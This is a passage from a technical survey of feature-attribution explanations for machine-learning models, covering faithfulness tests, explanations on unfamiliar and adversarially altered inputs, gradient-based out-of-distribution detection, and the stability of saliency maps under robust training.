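In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine fine-tuning with smaller removals. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed fraction of each input. To test an explanation, they remove a random part of the features it selects, never exceeding that fraction, so the test inputs should resemble those used in fine-tuning. They use the same copy for every explanation method, so the pattern of missing pixels in its training data can't reveal the correct class, as it can in ROAR.

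To check their test, Zheng and his co-authors degraded an explanation method in steps by adding increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. The standard test without fine-tuning sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

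Their formula is less suitable for wrong predictions. For one input, the standard score on which they build is

$$\mathbb{1}\big(y = f(x)\big) - \mathbb{1}\big(y = f(x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

where $f$ here returns the predicted class, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the selected features, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula uses the true class $y$. For the husky on snow, the first term is 0 because the prediction is wrong. Removing the snow corrects it, so the second term is 1 and the score is −1. An explanation that blames the ears scores 0, because removing them leaves the prediction wrong. The explanation that correctly identifies the cause of the error gets the lower score. Replacing $y$ with the predicted class would solve this: the snow would then score 1 and the ears 0.

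Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives less weight to ablated inputs that are far from the original data. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) does this by estimating how close each ablated input is to that data. The technique works with LIME and with two methods that cover up parts of an image, and it improved their results in most of the experiments.

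This kind of weighting brings back the choice between the model and the data. In the example with two models, (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, so a strict version would ignore them. Models A and B give the same answers on the remaining inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the explanation could no longer distinguish $x_1$ from $x_2$. The approach also assumes that some of the altered copies resemble the training data, but there may be none if the original input is itself out of distribution.

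## Explaining predictions on inputs unlike the training data

Suppose the wolf model receives a photograph of a cat with pointed ears sitting on snow. The model learned only about wolves and huskies, so the input is out of distribution and neither answer can be right. The cat has the same feature values as the husky on snow, so the model again predicts "wolf", and the attributions of 3 for snow and 1 for pointed ears are again exact. They also show that the model learned from its training data to associate snow with wolves, but they don't show that the animal is a cat.

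An explanation can also describe the calculation without showing anything the model learned. Models A and B in the previous section fit the same data but give different answers for the unfamiliar input (1, 0). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros attributes 1 to $x_1$ in model A and 11 in model B, and nothing to the other input. Both attributions are exact, but the data provide no reason to prefer 11 to 1. In a neural network, such values depend partly on the initial weights and the random seed.

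There are therefore three separate questions about an explanation: whether it describes the computation, whether it shows what the model learned, and whether it reveals that the input is unfamiliar. A gradient is a derivative, so it is equally exact for any input. Explanation methods that are themselves learned from data are more vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis, describes a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another and writes a reason. When it correctly labelled sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection, only 1.92% of its reasons were correct, and most of the others were nonsense or off-topic. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that explanations built from learned dictionaries of internal features also tend to lose faithfulness on out-of-distribution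 inputs.

### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected attributions to become less faithful outside the training domain. They fine-tuned the language model BERT separately on six datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each model on its own domain and on two others, for a total of 12 transfers between domains.

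They compared five attribution methods, using a random ranking of the tokens as a baseline. Two were integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. The third, DeepLift, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input of zeros. The fourth uses the model's attention weight for each token, and the fifth, scaled attention, multiplies those weights by their gradients.

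Chrysostomou and Aletras used reversed and rescaled measures, on which higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both scores are relative to the confidence that the model loses when it gets no text. Sufficiency is roughly the share of that loss that is prevented by keeping only the selected words, and comprehensiveness is roughly the share that results from removing them. They averaged the scores over selections of the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

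Contrary to their expectation, many scores rose outside the training domain. The results for the model trained on Yelp show why this is misleading:

| Test data | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Sufficiency: random | Margin | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (in domain) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
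| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

On SST, the words chosen by scaled attention preserve 45% of the confidence, up from 32% on Yelp. But random words preserve 41%, up from 23%, so the margin over random words fell by more than half. Most of scaled attention's increase occurs because the model keeps its prediction more easily when given any fragment of the text, so it is weak evidence about the method that chose the words. DeepLift's comprehensiveness also rose on both unfamiliar datasets, but its margin did not change.

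Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend relying on a method outside the training domain only if it beats random attributions, and treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. By this standard, their results do not show a general decline in faithfulness outside the training domain. For scaled attention, the best method overall, the sufficiency margin was larger than in the training domain for six of the 12 transfers, smaller for five and the same for one. The counts for comprehensiveness are identical.

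Other methods sometimes failed to beat random words. When the model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. DeepLift also fell short on the digital music model's own domain, where its sufficiency was 0.31 and that of random words was 0.34. The margin over random words also has a weakness, because it still depends on how the model responds to fragments of text, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

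The paper's examples suggest that attributions can show what a model learned even when the input is unfamiliar. For a short review of a musical instrument, the models trained on instruments and digital music both gave weight to "sound good". The pantry model concentrated on "Work great", and pantry reviews seldom discuss sound. Given a sentence about a film, the Yelp model focused on "behavior", a word Chrysostomou and Aletras consider more typical of restaurant reviews. These are a few chosen examples, but they fit the idea that a model relies on cues from its training domain when it is applied to a new one.

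More recent work still reports raw scores. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, tested explanations of a bird classifier on other North American birds, on distorted images and on objects such as peppers. They measured insertion, the average confidence as the highest-ranked regions of an image appear one by one, and deletion, the average confidence as those regions disappear. Higher insertion and lower deletion are better. For one existing method, insertion fell from 0.73 on familiar images to between 0.31 and 0.52 on the others, which they interpret as a severe loss of quality. However, deletion improved from 0.027 to between 0.017 and 0.026.

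A drop in the classifier's confidence could produce both changes. Suppose its confidence in the full image falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and every point on both curves shrinks in proportion. Insertion then falls from 0.73 to 0.41 and deletion from 0.027 to 0.015, although the ranking of the regions is just as good as before. A random ranking would have helped to separate the effect of lower confidence from that of worse rankings, but the study did not include one. Comparing methods on the same images avoids this problem. In those comparisons, the researchers' own method, which penalises regions where the network's gradients are unstable, raised insertion on all three unfamiliar datasets.

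Gupta and colleagues also expect a map for "cat" to highlight ears and whiskers even when the picture shows a dog, which is a standard of plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the network classified the dog as a cat because of the sofa underneath it, a faithful map would highlight the sofa.

### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

A faithful explanation may look absurd even for an ordinary test image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for very small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident prediction. Their search masks pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss costs the least confidence, and returns a small set $S$ for which

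$$f_{\hat{y}}(x_S) \geq \tau$$

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the sets contained less than 5% of the pixels on average, with the threshold $\tau$ at 99%. Four people who tried to classify 100 images reduced to 5% of their pixels got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. A ResNet-18 network classified 94.8% of such images correctly, compared with 95.2% of full images, and was slightly more confident on the reduced images than on the full ones.

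In the larger ImageNet photographs, the sets were often outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were patches of sky.

Masking 95% of an image creates a very unusual input, so the search might have found fragments to which the network responds oddly. To rule this out, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the fragments. A new ResNet-18 classified 95.0% of the test fragments correctly, compared with 51.3% for one trained and tested on random 5% selections. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that help predict the class.

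This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search keeps whichever pixels preserve the first network's prediction. The choice of pixels may therefore encode that prediction, and a new network could learn to decode it. Another ResNet-18, trained on full images, classified only 25.8% of the first network's fragments correctly. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own. It could also mean that some fragments depend on quirks of a single network.

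Either way, they argue, a method that describes such a network faithfully should return the nonsensical pixels, and one that favours sensible-looking regions could mislead people into trusting the network. They are right when the claim is only that certain pixels are enough for 99% confidence, since anyone can run the network on those pixels and check. If a person cannot see a bird in them, that reveals something about the network and is not a failure of the explanation.

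The sufficiency of those pixels does not show that the network relied on them when it classified the whole image, because many different sets may be sufficient for the same prediction. Carter and colleagues' second search algorithm, which uses gradients to remove pixels in batches, found sufficient sets in different places on the same kind of images. Removing a set from the full image and measuring the drop in confidence would test whether the network needed it.

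Misclassified images also had smaller sets on average than correctly classified ones, both among ordinary test images and among images with added noise, blur or other distortions. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made the sets larger, because fewer pixels can be removed before confidence falls below the threshold. The difference is an average over many images, so a small set does not show that a particular prediction is wrong.

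Carter and colleagues enlarged the sets by averaging several networks, or by randomly deleting 20% of the pixels in training and testing. For ResNet-18, the deletions raised accuracy on distorted images from 75.1% to 80.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point. Relying on more of the picture may therefore help a network handle unfamiliar inputs, although training with missing pixels could also have made it more robust directly.

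### What people notice

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* sorts defects by whether they lie in the data, the model or the input. To test whether attributions help to find such defects, Adebayo and colleagues created four and applied a wide range of attribution methods to each.

To test the effect of a misleading background, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, and the attributions emphasised the background. To test wrong labels, they swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. The attribution map for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one, with a structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. To test damaged weights, they repeated the randomisation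 test, and the maps from guided backpropagation and related methods again did not respond to changes in the upper layers.

The fourth fault was an OOD input. The researchers took small pictures of clothes from a dataset called Fashion MNIST and gave them to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. They compared each map with the map from a network trained on clothes. For the digit network, some of the results were:

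| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation of the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The maps from the two networks often looked alike, but for most methods their rankings of the pixels were unrelated. Someone who sees the outline of a shirt in the digit network's map could easily think that the network can recognize shirts. The near-zero correlations suggest that the attributions do depend on the network, but they do not by themselves provide a way to detect OOD inputs, because someone using the digit network has no clothes network for comparison. The experiment also did not measure how closely two clothes networks would agree.

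Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw pictures of dogs four at a time, with the breed the model had predicted and a map from one of three methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

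| Model | Median rating: gradient | Median rating: SmoothGrad | Median rating: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a model whose last layer had random weights, and a normal model given breeds outside the ten it was trained on. In these cases, as with random labels, they relied mainly on the predictions. A person who recognises the breeds can tell without a heat map that the predicted labels are wrong.

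The model that relied on the background is a better test of the maps, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures and participants could learn less about the fault from its predictions. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, and they rated this model lower than the normal one when the maps came from the gradient or SmoothGrad. But they did not reject it as firmly as the other faulty models. With integrated gradients, its average rating was 3.05, slightly above the normal model's 2.81.

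The study does not show how people would have rated the models without maps, since every question included one. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may rely less on the predictions when they don't know the subject. Someone unfamiliar with medical scans, for example, could not reject a wrong diagnosis as easily as someone who knows dogs could reject the label "beagle" for a poodle.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from gradients

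Attributions can differ in ways that people miss but a program can detect. *GAIA* (2023) observes that heat maps for OOD images tend to be messy, and calls one "meaningless". It then uses the gradients behind these maps to detect OOD images.

One of its two measures counts zeros. For each channel of a layer, a grid $A^k$ of $W \times H$ values, GAIA calculates the share of positions where the gradient of the predicted class's score is not zero:

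$$\epsilon_k = \frac{1}{WH}\,\left|\left\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial f_{\hat{y}}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \neq 0\right\}\right|$$

The first measure squares each internal feature's share of the credit for a prediction, sums the squares over the channels and layers, and takes the square root. Familiar images produce many zeros, at positions where small changes would not affect the prediction. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images produce far fewer, so credit is spread over more features and the map looks cluttered. The second measure uses the average gradient in each channel, much like the weights in Grad-CAM. These averages tend to be more extreme for OOD images.

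The table gives the share of OOD images that a detector missed, averaged over several OOD datasets, when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. Lower values are better.

| Training data and network | Counting non-zero gradients | Average gradients | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 3.3% | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 29.1% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 52.9% | 37.4% | 32.2% |

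Counting non-zero gradients worked extremely well on CIFAR-10, but neither measure beat the best earlier method on ImageNet. Results also varied with the network and the OOD data. With a different network trained on CIFAR-100, the count failed to detect 87% of the images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. *GAIA* also reports poorer performance on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

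These results indicate that attributions for OOD inputs carry information, because arbitrary attributions could not separate familiar from unfamiliar images so well. The maps are "meaningless" in the sense that they do not pick out an object, which makes them implausible, but the gradients accurately reflect the network's different response. However, the signal comes from statistics over hundreds of internal channels. A user looking at a single heat map does not see it and has no threshold for judging when a map is too messy.

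Later detectors use related ideas. One, described in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), adds up gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. Chen et al. (2025), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, mask the regions that a class activation map highlights and measure how much the network's internal features change. If they change a lot, the method treats the image as familiar. This resembles a comprehensiveness test in which a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. The same rule might not work for text classifiers, since the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose in seven of Chrysostomou and Aletras's 12 transfers.

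*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) slightly changes the network's weights instead of its input and records how the output probabilities respond, using 1,000 trusted examples for comparison. The version that can run while the model is in use was competitive with existing detectors but did not beat the best ones. A slower version that analyses inputs in bulk beat the best detectors on images very different from the training data.

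### Sufficient explanations and new domains

A faithful explanation of a model's prediction on a familiar input can also help predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar one. The 3 for snow is a reason to expect the wolf model to have trouble with wolves on grass. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) proves a version of this for graph neural networks (GNNs), which process graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

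Their result concerns modular networks, in which a detector selects part of the graph and a classifier is supposed to predict from that part alone. The selected part serves as the explanation, so the explanation is produced with the prediction and is not post-hoc. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested HardKuma, a text model of this kind. In nine of 12 transfers, it did not perform significantly differently from a similar model that read the full text.

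Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a network is not guaranteed to generalise even if its detector finds the part of the graph that determines the label in every domain, such as a group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic. The explanation must also be strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the rest of the graph affects the output. Otherwise, the prediction can change between domains, because the rest of the graph is what differs between them. For example, "pointed ears" might be a good way to recognise wolves anywhere, but giving the wolf model that explanation would not stop its answer from changing when there is no snow.

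They also derive a limit on how much the average probability of the correct label can differ between familiar and OOD data:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[p(y \mid G)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[p(y \mid G)\big]\Big| \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[k_1 \lambda_{\text{topo}} + k_2 \lambda_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}\big]$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{topo}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{feat}}$ measure how far the selected part differs from the correct one in its edges and its features. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how fast the network's output can change, and $\lambda_{\text{suff}}$ measures how much the output depends on the rest of the graph. Each $\lambda$ is a sum over the familiar and the OOD data. A small right-hand side guarantees similar performance in both settings, but performance can still be similar when the right-hand side is large. Calculating the right-hand side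 requires OOD data, which people may not have before they deploy a model.

In experiments with three networks on three artificial datasets, the difference in probability was smaller when the explanations were more faithful and closer to the correct part of the graph (correlation −0.83). Because the correlation combines these two properties, it does not show how much faithfulness contributed.

Existing modular networks often fail to be sufficient because information leaks from outside the selected part of the graph, for instance when the classifier averages over all the nodes at the end. Making it average only over the selected part improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. For a network called LECI on a dataset of coloured digits, this change raised faithfulness from 48 to 58 out of 100 and OOD accuracy from 26% to 58%. But on a dataset of molecules, combining it with two other changes lowered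 LECI's accuracy from 71% to 59% and halved its faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues suspect that no small part of the graph determines the label there, so forcing the network to choose one discards useful information.

Ordinary GNNs have no detector, so people have to explain them with post-hoc methods. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if such a network never maps two different graphs to the same internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of how it classifies a graph is the entire graph. This holds whatever the network has learned, so the explanation is useless. A shorter explanation has to leave out something that affects the output, and if that part changes in a new domain, the prediction may change too.

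## Explaining predictions on deliberately altered inputs

An explanation of an adversarial example should identify the attacker's alteration, since that is the only difference between the altered image and the original. The explanation may look like noise, because the alteration does.

Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. The weights form no visible pattern across the image. The classifier predicts "wolf" if the score is positive and "husky" otherwise. A photograph of a husky scores −2. An attacker then brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so together they raise it by 3, to 1, and the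 classifier predicts "wolf".

Integrated gradients with the original photograph as the baseline assigns every pixel an attribution of 0.0003. These attributions are exact, but the heat map is a uniform grey, and the gradient looks like static. A map that highlighted the dog would look more sensible but be wrong about the cause. If the dog fills a quarter of the picture, restoring its original pixels lowers the score only to 0.25, and the model still predicts "wolf".

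With a black baseline, the attribution map barely shows the change that reversed the prediction. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 has an attribution of 0.005 or −0.005 before the attack, and the attack adds only 0.0003, so the maps for the original and attacked images are almost identical even though the predictions are opposite. Both maps correctly show how each image differs from a black picture. To understand the reversal, the user needs to know how the attacked image differs from the original photograph, but users of an attacked system seldom have the original.

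Altering an input can change the prediction while barely changing the attributions, change the attributions but not the prediction, or change both. If both change, the model may be relying on different evidence. If only one changes, the cause may be the model, the explanation method or the choice of baseline.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The weights in this example look arbitrary, but a network may learn such weights from real regularities in its training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this often happens. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small alteration $\delta$:

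$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,g(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Training for accuracy alone does not favour ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To test this, Ilyas and his co-authors altered the training images of CIFAR-10 so that an existing network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then labelled each image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship", which a person would see as a mistake. Yet a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% expected from guessing.

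In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible shapes would lead to wrong answers. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. It must have learned from the faint patterns, and similar patterns must help to identify objects in unaltered photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

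Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of models that rely on such features cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. They warn that methods designed to produce tidier explanations hide features that the model uses to predict. Their conclusion may be too strong. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a faithful explanation might make some sense to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

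Some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one network rather than any predictive pattern. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug. To detect such bugs, they tested altered images on four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seeds. If the average output of the four also changes, the alteration has probably affected a pattern that all the networks learned from the data. If it hardly changes, the alteration exploits a bug in the attacked network.

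The mix depends on the size of the alteration. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of the successful adversarial examples moved the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255 (about 0.03, as in the example above), only 0.2% did. Networks trained on images designed to contain bugs were no more accurate than guessing on ordinary images (11.3% and 7.8%).

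A faithful attribution marks the pattern whether it is common in the data or matters only to this network, so the attribution alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Running other networks on the image can help distinguish them.

Another line of work looks for the cause inside the network. A network can represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of concept $j$ is

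$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from other concepts, and it is normally small because few concepts are active at once. But if an alteration activates 100 unrelated concepts by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with "wolf" by 0.1, the reading for "wolf" rises by 1.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used these overlaps to calculate which alterations should work best on small artificial networks. A standard attack found very similar alterations (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause. On their account, the alterations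 look like noise because they combine many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. A pixel map can show such an alteration exactly without revealing which internal features it activated.

### The same prediction with different attributions

Attributions can also change when the prediction does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, test this without an attacker. They subtract a constant from every input and adjust the network's first layer to cancel the change, so the adjusted network gives the same output for each shifted picture as the original network gives for the unshifted one.

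The wolf model, with its score of 3 · snow + 1 · pointed ears − 2, can illustrate the test. Record snow as 0 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, instead of 1 and 0, and change the constant from −2 to 1. For the husky on snow, the results are:

| | Original coding | Shifted coding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | snow 1, ears 1 | snow 0, ears 1 |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | snow 3, ears 1 | snow 3, ears 1 |
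| Gradient × input | snow 3, ears 1 | snow 0, ears 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | snow 3, ears 1 | snow 0, ears 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of no snow and no ears | snow 3, ears 1 | snow 3, ears 1 |

Kindermans et al. consider a method unreliable if its attributions change under such a shift. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline causes the problem. A baseline of zeros means "no snow" in the first coding and "snow" in the second, so the method makes a different comparison each time, and each attribution is exact for its own baseline. A user who sees only the heat map cannot tell which comparison it shows. Defining the baseline by what it depicts, instead of by its numbers, removes the problem.

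Small changes to the picture itself can have a similar effect. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift on photographs that a network had classified correctly. They found nearly invisible alterations that left the predicted label unchanged but moved the attributions dramatically, sometimes to regions no one would consider relevant. Explanations based on the most influential training examples were vulnerable too. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that attackers can also redirect the explanation maps of CLIP-based models while preserving their predictions. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also build models that cause methods such as LIME and SHAP to produce misleading explanations.

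Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. Two scans could look the same and receive the same diagnosis but produce different heat maps, leading the doctor to biopsy different places. That would be dangerous even if both maps described the network accurately.

### Whether explanations should be stable

Results like these have led many researchers to demand that similar inputs receive similar explanations. A simple function shows why a faithful method may fail to meet that demand. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly, and compare two nearby points:

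| | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.01 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zeros | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

The gradient correctly shifts entirely from $x_1$ to $x_2$. At the first point, a slight increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a slight increase in $x_2$ has no effect, while at the second point the reverse is true. A gradient method that gave the same answer at both points would be wrong about at least one of them. Shapley values barely change because they average the effects of removing features completely, and those effects are nearly the same at both points.

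Deep ReLU networks contain a very large number of such switches. Sarpong and Commey explain that a ReLU network's output is made up of connected linear pieces, and that its gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the borders. A small change to an image near a border can therefore leave the prediction the same but produce a very different gradient map.

For a smooth model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on how far the gradient can move:

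$$\big\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\big\| \;\leq\; \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\|$$

The right-hand side depends only on the distance between the inputs, the model's curvature $H''$, and the size of the model's weights. Demanding stable gradients therefore means demanding a smoother model. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a typology of failures, likewise argues that instability may be a defect or a desirable sign that the explanation follows steep changes in the model.

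Some instability does come from the explanation method. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran LIME several times on the same image and network with different random seeds and got different explanations. Because only the seed changed, the differences cannot reflect anything the model did. Repeating an explanation with new seeds is an easy way to detect this problem.

An explanation can also easily be stable without being faithful. An edge detector, for example, returns nearly the same outline for two nearly identical photographs without using the model at all. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map may still highlight a misleading region.

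"Stable" can also mean consistent across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (one nearly determines another), no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across models. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different features in a correlated pair, so their faithful rankings can differ.

### Attributions of robustly trained models

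If the model causes the instability, changing the model should reduce it. Adversarial training changes a network by training it to label correctly images that have been altered to make it fail. Bansal and colleagues compared two ordinary ImageNet classifiers with adversarially trained versions on 1,735 photographs that all four classified correctly. They added random noise to each photograph and compared the gradient maps before and after. The rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks as for the ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks' maps also showed the outlines of objects, while the ordinary networks' maps looked like static.

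Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical reason for the cleaner maps. In a linear model, changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the example at the start of this section, that is 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 3. Protecting a model against such changes means keeping the sum of the absolute gradients small, and penalties on this sum tend to push many gradients to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks. As the data and the network grow and the alterations shrink at suitable rates, a method closely related to adversarial training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that keeps both this sum and the model's complexity low.

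The robust ResNet-50 in Bansal and colleagues' study gave steadier maps but classified only 56% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Bhusal and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training makes maps sparser and steadier under noise. But the robust networks did worse on all three of their datasets on a measure that relates changes in the explanation to changes in the model's output. That result is ambiguous, because a robust network's output barely moves under noise, and dividing by a small change in output can give a bad score even when the map changes little.

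Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a gradient map made them trust the classification. The rating was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for robust ones. The robust networks' cleaner maps were more convincing, but ROAD, the removal test discussed earlier, showed little or no gain in faithfulness. ROAD scores went from 0.22 to 0.21 on pictures of clothes and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. Robust training changes the model being explained and does not correct the explanation, because the gradient is an exact derivative for both kinds of network.

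Making the map less noisy without changing the model can mislead viewers. Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made an ordinary network's map up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's gradient map. Guided backpropagation raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. A viewer could conclude that both networks rely on the same visible shapes, although they respond very differently to small alterations.

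Most of this evidence comes from images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cautions that in other kinds of data, robust features may not match anything people perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

### What attributions imply about altered inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite an analysis of clinical trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They prove that such inferences can fail badly.

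Four models with a single input feature $x$ show the problem. The input to explain is $x = 2$ and the baseline is $x = 0$. With only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness must attribute to it the whole difference between the model's outputs at $x = 2$ and $x = 0$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Gradient at 2 | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
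| $\lvert x - 1 \rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x - 1$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $\min(2x - 1,\; 3 - x)$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

In the second model, the feature has an attribution of zero, yet raising it from 2 to 3 doubles the output. The third model behaves the same as the second for every $x$ above 1, but the attribution is 2. In the fourth model, the attribution is also 2, but raising the feature lowers the output. All three attributions correctly measure the difference from the baseline, but that difference does not determine how the model behaves near $x = 2$.

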